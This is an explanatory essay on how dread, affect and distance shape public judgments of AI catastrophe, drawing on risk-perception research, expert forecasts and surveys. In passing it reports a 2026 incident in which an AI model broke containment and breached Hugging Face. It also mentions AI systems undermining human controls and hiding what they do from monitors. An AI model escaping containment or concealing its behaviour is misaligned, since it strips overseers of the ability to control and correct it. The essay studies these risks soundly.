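# How the psychology of dread and distance shapes judgments of AI catastrophe

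## What would it mean to judge the risk of AI catastrophe wrongly?

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. The two main routes to it are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use an AI system as a weapon, for example to help make a pathogen or attack a country's power and water supply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, either because the systems undermine the controls or because people passively give control up. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some experts find human extinction plausible, while others find it implausible because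 they expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Few people with a view on AI catastrophe have studied the dispute over it. The rest judge AI much as they judge other hazards, and psychologists have found that such judgments depend partly on how a hazard feels. Dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, deadly and involuntary, should increase fear of an AI catastrophe. A person's general feeling about AI could increase or reduce that fear, since someone who enjoys using a chatbot may think the technology safer than it is, and someone who resents it may think it more dangerous. Distance should reduce worry, because a disaster with no precedent and no date is hard to picture. People might therefore overrate the danger, underrate it, or overrate some aspects of it and underrate others. To find out which, we have to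 define what people are judging and what would count as getting it wrong.

### Probability, worry and priority

Judged probability is how likely a person says an outcome is. Worry is how much concern the person feels or reports about it. Priority is how high the person ranks the issue against others when they must choose. Suppose three people answer questions about one form of catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

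| | Judged probability | Worry (0 to 10) | Rank among ten issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 20% | 2 | 9th |
| Joel | 1% | 9 | 8th |
| Ines | 1% | 2 | 2nd |

Marta thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly likely, but she rarely thinks about it and ranks it below rents and hospitals. Joel thinks it's unlikely but loses sleep over it. He ranks it low because he doubts that any government could do much about it. Ines worries as little as Marta does, but she ranks the issue high because she has worked out that a 1% chance of losing 800 million people amounts to eight million expected deaths. A pollster who asked only about probability would call Marta the most concerned of the three, while a question about worry would point to Joel and one about priorities to Ines.

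Real people's worry can also differ from their judgment of a risk. *Worry and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) found only a weak correlation between how large people judged a risk to be and how much they worried about it. *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2000) found a closer link in a survey of 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. The people who most wanted action were mostly those who worried most, and worry in turn depended largely on judged probability. Across the different risks that one person rated, worry and probability both mattered. These findings are in some tension with Sjöberg's. Still, if probability affects the desire for action largely through worry, someone like Marta may want little done about something she expects but doesn't worry about.

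The link to probability may be weaker still when nobody knows the odds. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) studied how much people would pay to insure against an unlikely loss. When the odds were vague, worry affected the amount much more than judged probability did, and multiplying the vague probability by a thousand barely changed what people would pay. The odds of AI catastrophe are also vague, but buying insurance is a private decision about money, so the result may not carry over to views on public policy.

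Surveys about AI can easily blur these distinctions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) first asked people how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. A low score could have meant either "this won't happen" or "this wouldn't matter much". They realised that the question might mix up likelihood with severity, so in later experiments they asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately. In the last of these, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms but about equal to them in impact.

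Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, make the general point that what people think about AI differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. They drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023. The vast majority of the public-opinion questions in it measure what people think, and there is less evidence on how much they worry about AI or how highly they prioritize it as an issue.

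### The missing accident record

For most hazards, people can partly check their judgments against a count of past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe. *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, July 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. But no incident has come near mass death, and there is no accepted way to infer the risk of a catastrophe from smaller incidents.

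*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AI with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate the frequency of larger impacts that no one has seen. This works because small and large asteroids obey the same physics, whereas AI systems change from one year to the next. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* adds that deaths from AI are too few to give a good trendline, and that any trendline would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction but would describe today's technology rather than the technology people fear.

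Some people estimate the risk by treating AI as a member of a broader class of past events, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that caused mass deaths. But the choice of class largely determines the estimate. Freitas Groff (2023) combined and interpreted such classes in different ways and got starting estimates for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff sees these figures as a non-speculative case for concern. Narayanan and Kapoor think we learn nothing from such comparisons about the questions that matter, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it. Also, if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to correct the people who had called it impossible.

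Expert forecasts fill part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

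These figures need careful reading because "catastrophe" covers very different amounts of harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in damage, as catastrophic, and its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The institute's panel gave a median of 1% for 2030, even with rapid progress. But the two panels may not disagree at all, because the institute's threshold was a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people.

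Forecasters' track records also do little to show whose estimate of the risk is right. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which now have known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. But forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how high they put the long-run risks. So there is no obvious way to choose between the tournament's median AI expert, who gave AI extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, and its median superforecaster,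 who gave it 0.38%.

More practice on ordinary questions would hardly help, as a thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor shows. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under another, the Brier score. No human has a forecasting record long enough to show whether they exaggerate tiny risks in this way.

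Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such estimates should not guide policy. They have a point when a policy heavily burdens people who could reasonably reject the estimates. But a government that does nothing is also judging how much the risk matters, and has no better estimate to base that on. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The forecasts are only a rough guide to whether people misjudge the risk, but they are of some use because they lend little support to anyone certain of doom or safety.

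### Three tests of misweighting

Psychologists evaluate judgments by two standards, correspondence and coherence, which *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) draws from Kenneth Hammond's work. A judgment has correspondence if it matches the facts, and judgments have coherence if they obey the rules of logic or some other formal model. These standards can provide three tests of whether a person gives AI catastrophe the wrong weight.

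The most direct way to tell whether someone misjudges a risk is to compare their probability with the best available estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey allows this comparison for a harm well short of catastrophe: an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the general public 35%. If the experts are right, the public underrates that danger. There is much less reason to assume that experts are right about the probability of full-scale catastrophe.

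Researchers can also test whether a person's stated beliefs are consistent with each other, without knowing the truth. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Anyone who wins by five has also won by one, so the two forecasts cannot both be right, though neither looks odd alone. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies more checks of this kind to AI forecasters. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the answer.

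Marta gave a 20% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Suppose she also gives a 12% chance that *anything* does, AI included. She has contradicted herself, whatever the true probability is. She could cut the AI figure to 12% or less, raise the other to 20% or more, or move both. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer any of these repairs, and splitting the difference might make the better of her two answers worse. The institute's experts pass this check, with medians of 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, assuming rapid AI progress. A person can pass and still be wrong, but coherence and accuracy do seem somewhat connected. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, superforecasters equalled or beat less accurate forecasters on tests of coherence.

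The remaining test is whether the person treats comparable hazards consistently. Suppose Marta has raised her all-causes figure to 25%, so her probabilities no longer conflict. She gives a 2% chance to a pandemic with the same death toll as an AI catastrophe, which she thinks is ten times as likely, and she regards the deaths as equally bad. Yet she wants her government to spend $10 billion a year on preventing pandemics and $1 billion on preventing AI catastrophe.

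Whether that is inconsistent depends on one more belief. The economist Charles Jones supplies the arithmetic. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the best level of spending follows a simple rule:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years as a multiple of their yearly consumption. Marta's value of life is the same for AI and pandemics, so it cancels out. She thinks the risk from AI is ten times the risk from pandemics but budgets a tenth as much for it, which makes sense only if she thinks spending is a hundredth as effective against AI. Joel, who doubts that governments can do anything, might well think so. If Marta believes that spending is about equally effective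 against both, she can't consistently hold all of her judgments.

Suppose her 2% estimate for the pandemic and the $10 billion she wants for it are both correct. If the true chance of the AI catastrophe is 20%, as she estimates, she should want $100 billion for AI, and the $1 billion she asks for is far too little. If the true chance is 0.1%, she should want $500 million, so she is asking for twice the right sum and overstating the probability two-hundredfold. Her judgments are inconsistent in both cases, so the test can detect the inconsistency but not whether she overrates or underrates the risk from AI.

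Comparison is also almost the only way to test whether a level of worry is reasonable, because worry has no natural unit. Nobody can show that nine out of ten is too much worry about a 1% chance of mass death. But if Joel worries at nine about an AI catastrophe and at two about a pandemic that he thinks is equally likely and would kill as many people, it is fair to ask him why.

Jones in effect applies the same test to a whole country. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Using cautious values in the rule above (0.01 × 1% × 180), Jones calculates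 that spending on AI risk should be at least 1.8% of GDP, even if we place no value on future generations.

The result has the same gap as Marta's case. Jones concedes that there is little sense that the Covid spending was optimal, so a reader could as easily decide that the country overreacted to Covid as that it neglects AI. His 1% is an expert guess, and in some of his scenarios, where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, the right amount to spend is nothing. A reader could also deny that the two hazards are comparable. Covid was already killing people when the economy shut down, while an AI catastrophe would be harder to reverse and might leave no survivors. Someone who treats the two differently for these reasons is not obviously mistaken, even if dread first drew their attention to the reasons.

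## What makes a hazard dreaded, and how does AI compare?

People fear some hazards far more than others that kill just as many, and psychologists have been trying to explain why since the 1970s. The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to work out which risks a society accepts. He assumed that people had found a reasonable balance between each technology's dangers and benefits by trial and error. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) instead asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's benefit to society. Others rated its risk of death, giving the least risky item a 10 and an item that seemed twice as risky a 20. Everyone also said how much safer each item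 would have to be before they would accept it.

Researchers call the overall rating perceived risk. A person can call something risky because it is likely to kill, because it would kill many people, or both, so perceived risk is not the same as judged probability.

Participants then rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, how precisely scientists know it, whether skill or care can protect a person, whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. This approach, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for a few underlying dimensions, is called the psychometric paradigm.

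### From nine ratings to two dimensions

Thirty hazards with nine ratings each are hard to take in, and the ratings overlap. Factor analysis measures the overlap and uses it to combine the nine ratings into a shorter list. Four hazards and four scales are enough to show how. The figures below are average ratings by 75 Americans in 2013. They come from *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the 1978 study online.

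| | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Delayed | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Food colouring | 2.6 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Bicycles | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Hazards that kill many people at once also tend to be dreaded. The correlation between those two columns is 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Delayed harm and being unknown are also closely correlated, at 0.93. The correlations between the two pairs are weak, ranging from −0.08 to −0.38, so the four columns contain roughly two pieces of information.

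The next step replaces the columns with factors, which are weighted sums of the ratings. A computer picks the weights so that the first factor captures as much of the difference between hazards as one number can. It then builds a second factor, uncorrelated with the first, from the remaining differences. Together, the two factors capture about 98% of the differences in this small table. You can approximate them by hand by averaging the two columns in each pair. Nuclear power then scores 5.6 on the first pair and 4.0 on the second, aviation 5.2 and 2.5, food colouring 2.3 and 5.3, and bicycles 2.0 and 2.7. The four hazards are far apart when plotted on a chart.

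Researchers choose a name for each factor by looking at which scales go together, and here "dread" and "unknown" would be natural names. They judge this from the loadings, which are the correlations between each scale and each factor. These are the loadings for all thirty hazards in the original study and the replication, with every scale oriented so that a higher number is more worrying.

| | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
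|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

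In both years the unknown factor was mainly about newness, delay and lack of knowledge. In 1978 hazards that people dreaded, or that could kill many at once, also tended to score high on it, but by 2013 those two qualities were part of the dread factor alone. The dread factor in 1978 was mostly about whether a mishap would kill, which is why its discoverers first called it "severity", and lack of control contributed little to it. The idea that people dread what they cannot control and did not choose comes from later studies by Slovic's group, and the 2013 ratings are consistent with it. Dread accounted for 21% of the differences between hazards in 1978 and 37% in 2013, while the unknown factor's share fell from 59% to 47%. Some studies also find a third factor, the number of people exposed (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*).

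### What dread predicts

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the best-known account of these findings. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people think it is, the more they want the risk reduced and the more strictly they want it regulated. A hazard's score on unknown risk is much less closely related to these judgments.

The replication supports the first of these claims. Dread and unknown risk together accounted for 60% of the variation in perceived risk. But at a given level of dread, people judged better-known hazards to be riskier. A one-unit rise in dread added about 4.4 points to perceived risk, while a one-unit rise in unknown risk lowered it by about 4.5. The choice of hazards could explain this. The least understood items on the list include food colouring and food preservatives, which few people fear much, and the best understood include handguns and smoking. A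 list that included an engineered virus might produce a different result.

The link between perceived risk and wanting something done about it was much weaker in 2013 than in 1978. In 1978, the riskier an item seemed, the safer people wanted it to be, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all thirty items, yet on average participants found their level of risk about acceptable. They wanted motor vehicles, which they thought less risky, to be five to eight times safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the hazards have become safer, and that the League's members may have had stricter standards. Some participants may also have clicked "acceptable" because it let them skip a follow-up question in a survey that took about ninety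 minutes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who dread AI will also want governments to act on it.

Slovic's group also asked 15 professional risk assessors to judge the thirty items. *Perception of risk* reports that the League's members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League ranked them 22nd. The experts' judgments closely followed the number of people each hazard killed per year. They gave the hazards much the same ratings as everyone else on the nine qualities, including those that made nuclear power frightening, but they didn't count those qualities as part of the risk. So some of the disagreement was about what "risky" means. The sample supports little more than that, because the 15 experts came from mixed professions and few of them can have been authorities on hazards as different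 as radiation and mountain climbing.

Slovic used the same two dimensions to explain why small accidents sometimes have huge effects. A train wreck that kills many people disturbs few beyond the families involved, because people understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and turned many people against the nuclear industry. Slovic calls such an accident a signal because people take it as evidence of how likely something worse is.

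An accident is a stronger signal of risk when the hazard is unfamiliar. Suppose you are 90% sure that a new kind of plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years, and you allow a 10% chance that the true rate is once in 100 years. If an accident happens in the first year, you should now be about 92% sure of the higher rate. A train wreck would hardly change your estimate for trains, because you already knew how often they crash. A breach like the one at Hugging Face in 2026 could be a strong signal, like the plant accident, because nobody has a settled estimate of the accident rate for AI.

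What people learn from a signal is less predictable. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes that social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the public's response to an event, so the technical size of a risk is a poor guide to its effects on society. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compares a survey of a small sample just before the 1986 reactor disaster with another survey just after it. After the disaster, people dreaded nuclear power more and had a stronger sense that the risk was known, but they rated its consequences as less severe. Perhaps the accident, though terrible, was less bad than some of them had imagined. If so, an AI disaster that killed fifty people could make people dread AI more while making extinction seem less plausible.

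### The trouble with averages

For most of these results, researchers averaged people's ratings of each hazard on each scale and then correlated the averages. Lennart Sjöberg is the critic most associated with the objection that this makes the theory look much stronger than it is. Averages can correlate strongly even when dread is a poor predictor of what any one person thinks.

Averaging alone can produce this inflation. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in each person's risk ratings follows a dread that everyone shares, and the rest comes from personal quirks, such as a cousin in the nuclear industry, a fear of flying or a careless click. If the quirks are independent, averaging the ratings of 100 such people cuts the variance from quirks to a hundredth of what it was but leaves the shared variance unchanged. Dread then explains 97% of the variation in the average ratings, up from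 25% for each person, though no individual's ratings have become more predictable.

Real data show a gap of this kind. For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers and correlated each person's dread of a digital hazard with how risky that person thought it was. Across seven hazards, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, so dread accounted for between 7% and 22% of the differences between people in perceived risk. Dread and unknown risk together explained 60% in the American averages, but that figure compares hazards, whereas the Italian one compares people who rated the same hazard. Sjöberg's point is partly that a theory that explains why the public fears reactors more than bicycles may not explain why one person fears reactors more than another does.

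Even the two dimensions can fail to separate in individual people's answers. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) asked 3,203 Americans about either climate change or the coronavirus pandemic, using questions adapted from the psychometric literature. When they looked for factors without specifying them in advance, they found one that combined threat, dread and moral concern, while the remaining questions formed no clear pattern. For climate change, the questions about knowledge did not separate from dread at all. A simpler model, which sorted only seven questions into the two classic factors, came closest to fitting the data.

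Defenders of the paradigm can fairly reply that averages are appropriate for studying public reactions as a whole. A regulator who wants to know why people in general object to one technology and tolerate another can treat individual differences as noise. The ranking of hazards is also stable. The thirty items' ranks for perceived risk in 1978 and 2013 have a correlation of 0.83, even though the second study used a more varied sample. The largest test so far, reported in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), also guarded against two simpler explanations for the paradigm's success.

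Their dataset, the Basel Risk Norms, covers 1,004 sources of risk. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky the items were and a separate group of 2,360 rated the nine qualities, so a strong connection between the two could not come from some people rating everything high. The nine qualities also predicted 81.8% of the variation in average riskiness among items left out when fitting the model. This shows that the pattern extends far beyond the thirty hazards of 1978, but it doesn't answer Sjöberg's criticism, because these were still averages.

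It also shows that the two-dimensional map is too simple. With 1,004 items, one dimension explained far more of the variation than any other. It was largely dread, and it had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and some of the scales expected to belong to it, such as newness and being unknown to those exposed, were at least as closely related to the first. The nine qualities also don't cover everything. When Hussain and colleagues added data on the words that people freely associate with each item, the share of variation they could predict rose to 91%. Part of what the nine scales had missed was whether people simply felt good or bad about an item, which the next section discusses. "Dread" is therefore a dependable concept, at least for averages, but "unknown risk" is less well defined, and its effects depend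 a good deal on which hazards are included.

### Where people place AI

Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items in the Basel Risk Norms. The article does not discuss its scores, but they are in the data that the researchers have posted. The scores predate the public launch of ChatGPT, as participants finished their ratings some weeks earlier, on 10 October 2022. Each item was also just a name of one or two words, so someone who read "artificial intelligence" might have thought of a chess program, a film villain or a factory robot.

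The Italian survey is more recent, and it defined AI. Carbone and colleagues ran it in April 2025 with 156 workers from the IT sector and 144 from other sectors. Participants rated seven hazards for overall risk and then on nine qualities much like the original ones, all on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the quality ratings into a dread score and an unknown score.

| | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown |
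|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

The article places generative AI in the quarter of the map where both dread and unknown risk are high. Its unknown-risk score is by far the highest of the seven hazards, but its dread score is only the fourth highest and not far above the middle of the scale. People also thought it much less risky than phishing. How unknown a person found generative AI had almost no correlation with how risky they thought it was (−0.05). Dread had a correlation of 0.47 with perceived risk, the strongest for any of the seven hazards. So the people who saw generative AI as risky tended to be those who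 found it uncontrollable, fatal or terrifying.

AI felt unfamiliar even to people with technical knowledge. The researchers grouped participants into four clusters by how they answered. One cluster of 37 people, more than three quarters of them from the IT sector, regarded most digital threats as serious but well understood. They rated generative AI 4.07 for unknown risk and everything else on the list below 3.

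None of this measures fear of extinction. The survey defined generative AI as technology that creates text, images and video similar to those made by humans, gave examples including ChatGPT and DALL-E, and presented it alongside stolen passwords. A participant who gave it a low score for fatality was probably right about the technology described. Most other research on public views of AI has the same limit, because it asks about "AI" in general or about everyday uses. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically new and hard to control, but takes that description from earlier work. Its own analysis used survey answers from 5,255 Americans to group people by their concerns. It put 29% in a group called "Extreme Alarm" and 43% in one called "Concerned Pragmatists", a division that a single national average would have hidden.

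### Where AI catastrophe would fall

We can get some idea of how people would rate an AI catastrophe on each quality, but we are inferring this from what the scales measure and how people rated other hazards.

*Control.* The original question was whether a person can avoid death through their own skill or diligence. Someone who uses a chatbot has a good deal of control, since they can check its answers or close the window. They have no comparable way to protect themselves from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control. In 2013 people rated nuclear power, commercial aviation and surgery lowest for control, though a pilot or a surgeon is still in charge of the last two. Nobody would be in charge if humanity lost control of AI, and in a catastrophe caused by misuse, the person in control would want the harm. Both kinds of catastrophe should score near the uncontrollable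 extreme of this scale, which was one of those most closely tied to dread in the 2013 ratings.

*Voluntariness.* An AI catastrophe would kill people who have never used AI along with everyone else. Nuclear power was rated the most involuntary of the thirty hazards, at 5.1 out of 7, and AI catastrophe would probably score at least as high. Everyday AI is harder to place, because many people choose to use it while employers or banks impose it on others. The later studies of dread also include unfairness, meaning that some people get the benefits of a technology while others bear the risk. Someone who thinks that a few companies are gambling with everyone's lives will probably give AI a high score for unfairness too.

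*Fatality.* Extinction is as deadly as anything can be, but the rating scale barely separates it from much smaller disasters. Commercial aviation scored 6.0 out of 7 for killing large numbers of people at once, and a plane crash kills a few hundred. That leaves one point to separate a plane crash from the death of eight billion people. AI catastrophe as defined here also includes permanent loss of human control, which need not kill anyone. A person might give that a low score for fatality and still find it horrifying.

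*Newness and knowledge.* An unprecedented AI disaster would be new by definition, but AI itself is becoming familiar. In 1978, nuclear power stood far apart from the other hazards on both dimensions. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of thirty on unknown risk but still rated highest on the scale of gut-level dread. People could likewise get used to AI without finding its worst outcomes any less terrible.

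AI catastrophe differs most from the hazards psychologists have usually studied in how well science understands it. In 2013 people thought science understood all thirty hazards fairly well. Food colouring had the worst score, at only 3.2 on a scale where 7 means not known at all. Experts on AI, however, disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible. Among the thirty hazards, those that were less known were also less feared, but this may not hold for a risk that scientists themselves do not understand.

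*Delay.* On this scale, people rate whether a hazard kills immediately or later, as smoking does. AI catastrophe could reasonably be rated either way, because it may be decades away but might kill within days once it began. Two people picturing the same disaster could therefore mark opposite ends of the scale. The later discussion of psychological distance covers whether a far-off date also makes a threat feel less pressing.

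*Observability* was not one of the nine original scales, but later studies include whether people can see a hazard as part of unknown risk, with radiation as the standard example of one they can't. A dangerous flaw in an AI system could be just as invisible to the public, and possibly to its developers. Experts who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time are predicting that the risk will be observable. People who agree with them should score AI lower on this part of unknown risk than people who think a capable system could hide what it is doing.

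AI catastrophe should score very high on dread and high on unknown risk, roughly where nuclear power stood in 1978. If Slovic was right about the effects of dread, people who have such a catastrophe in mind should call AI very risky and want it strictly regulated. The Italian workers rated generative AI below the midpoint for risk, most likely because they were asked about something much milder. To measure dread of the catastrophe itself, researchers would have to describe it to people and have them rate it alongside nuclear war and an engineered pandemic.

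Even that would leave out what people disagree about most, which is how likely an AI catastrophe is. Most of the nine scales measure what a harm is like, and none measures its probability. This mattered less in 1978, because nobody doubted that cars, guns and cigarettes kill people. Joel, who rates his worry at nine out of ten but puts the danger at 1%, could give AI the worst rating on every scale without raising that estimate.

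## Does how people feel about AI change how dangerous they think it is?

In 1978, people tended to judge the hazards they thought most beneficial to be the least risky. This is odd, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain should be fairly useful. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic offered an explanation in 1994. They found that people who liked an activity judged its risks to be low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. Perhaps people base both judgments on their overall good or bad feeling about a thing, which psychologists call affect. This shortcut is known as the affect heuristic. If people use it for AI, their opinion of chatbots or of the companies behind them could change how dangerous they think AI is, even if they have learned nothing about the danger.

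### Hurried judgments and one-sided facts

The 1994 finding could also arise if people, when asked about a technology's risk, subtract its benefits and report what is left. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to rule this out with two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

In the first experiment, 54 students in Western Australia rated 23 items, including cars and chemical plants, separately for risk and benefit. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, with an on-screen countdown and a beep if they were late. The rest had no time limit. Weighing risks against benefits takes more thought than reacting with a feeling, so if feeling connects the two judgments, hurrying people should strengthen the connection.

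For 19 of the 23 items, the tendency to see less risk where they saw more benefit was stronger among hurried students than unhurried ones. For alcohol, the correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk was close to zero among unhurried students (0.07) but −0.71 among hurried students. For nuclear power it went from −0.07 to −0.30, and the average across all items went from −0.12 to −0.37. But when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the difference between the groups was only borderline statistically significant. With 54 students, the experiment is suggestive at best.

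In the second, larger experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record and the federal regulators stationed at every plant, but not its benefits. Readers' average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

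The texts moved the judgment they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgment moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that the risks were high lowered people's benefit ratings by about 1.0 point, and reading that the risks were low raised those ratings by 0.7. Reading that the benefits were high lowered risk ratings by 0.6, but reading that the benefits were low did not raise risk ratings. If the same pattern holds for AI, praising its usefulness should make it seem safer, but dismissing it as useless hype should not make it seem more dangerous.

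Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling is the cause. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The time-pressure experiment is better evidence about feeling, but they did not repeat it. Participants also rated how risky each technology was, not how likely it was to cause harm. People generally agree that extinction would be bad, so for an AI catastrophe we mainly need to know whether feeling changes how likely they think it is.

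### When fear ignores the odds

The affect heuristic describes how feelings shape a judgment, but feelings can also bypass judgment. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that people assess how likely and how bad a risk is, and at the same time feel fear, worry or dread about it. The two responses affect each other, but fear also depends on things that a calm assessment would leave out, such as how immediate the threat is. When fear conflicts with the assessment, fear often determines what people do. Many people are frightened of plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but hardly think about car accidents, which are more likely.

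Joel rates his worry about a catastrophe at nine out of ten but considers it only 1% likely. If he were relying on the affect heuristic, his dread should have raised that estimate. His case fits the account of Loewenstein and colleagues well, since they argue that a person can strongly dread something he considers unlikely.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when a risk provokes strong emotion, people tend to disregard how unlikely it is. He and the economist Richard Zeckhauser tested this by asking law students at Harvard and the University of Chicago what they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of cancer (Reason, *Fear Itself*, 2011). Students who had read an emotional account of the disease would pay four times as much (Reason, *Fear Factor*, 2011). When the description was vivid, making the risk ten times larger did not change what people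 would pay. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), Sunstein and Zeckhauser conclude that fear leads people to exaggerate the benefits of protective measures, and so leads governments to overreact.

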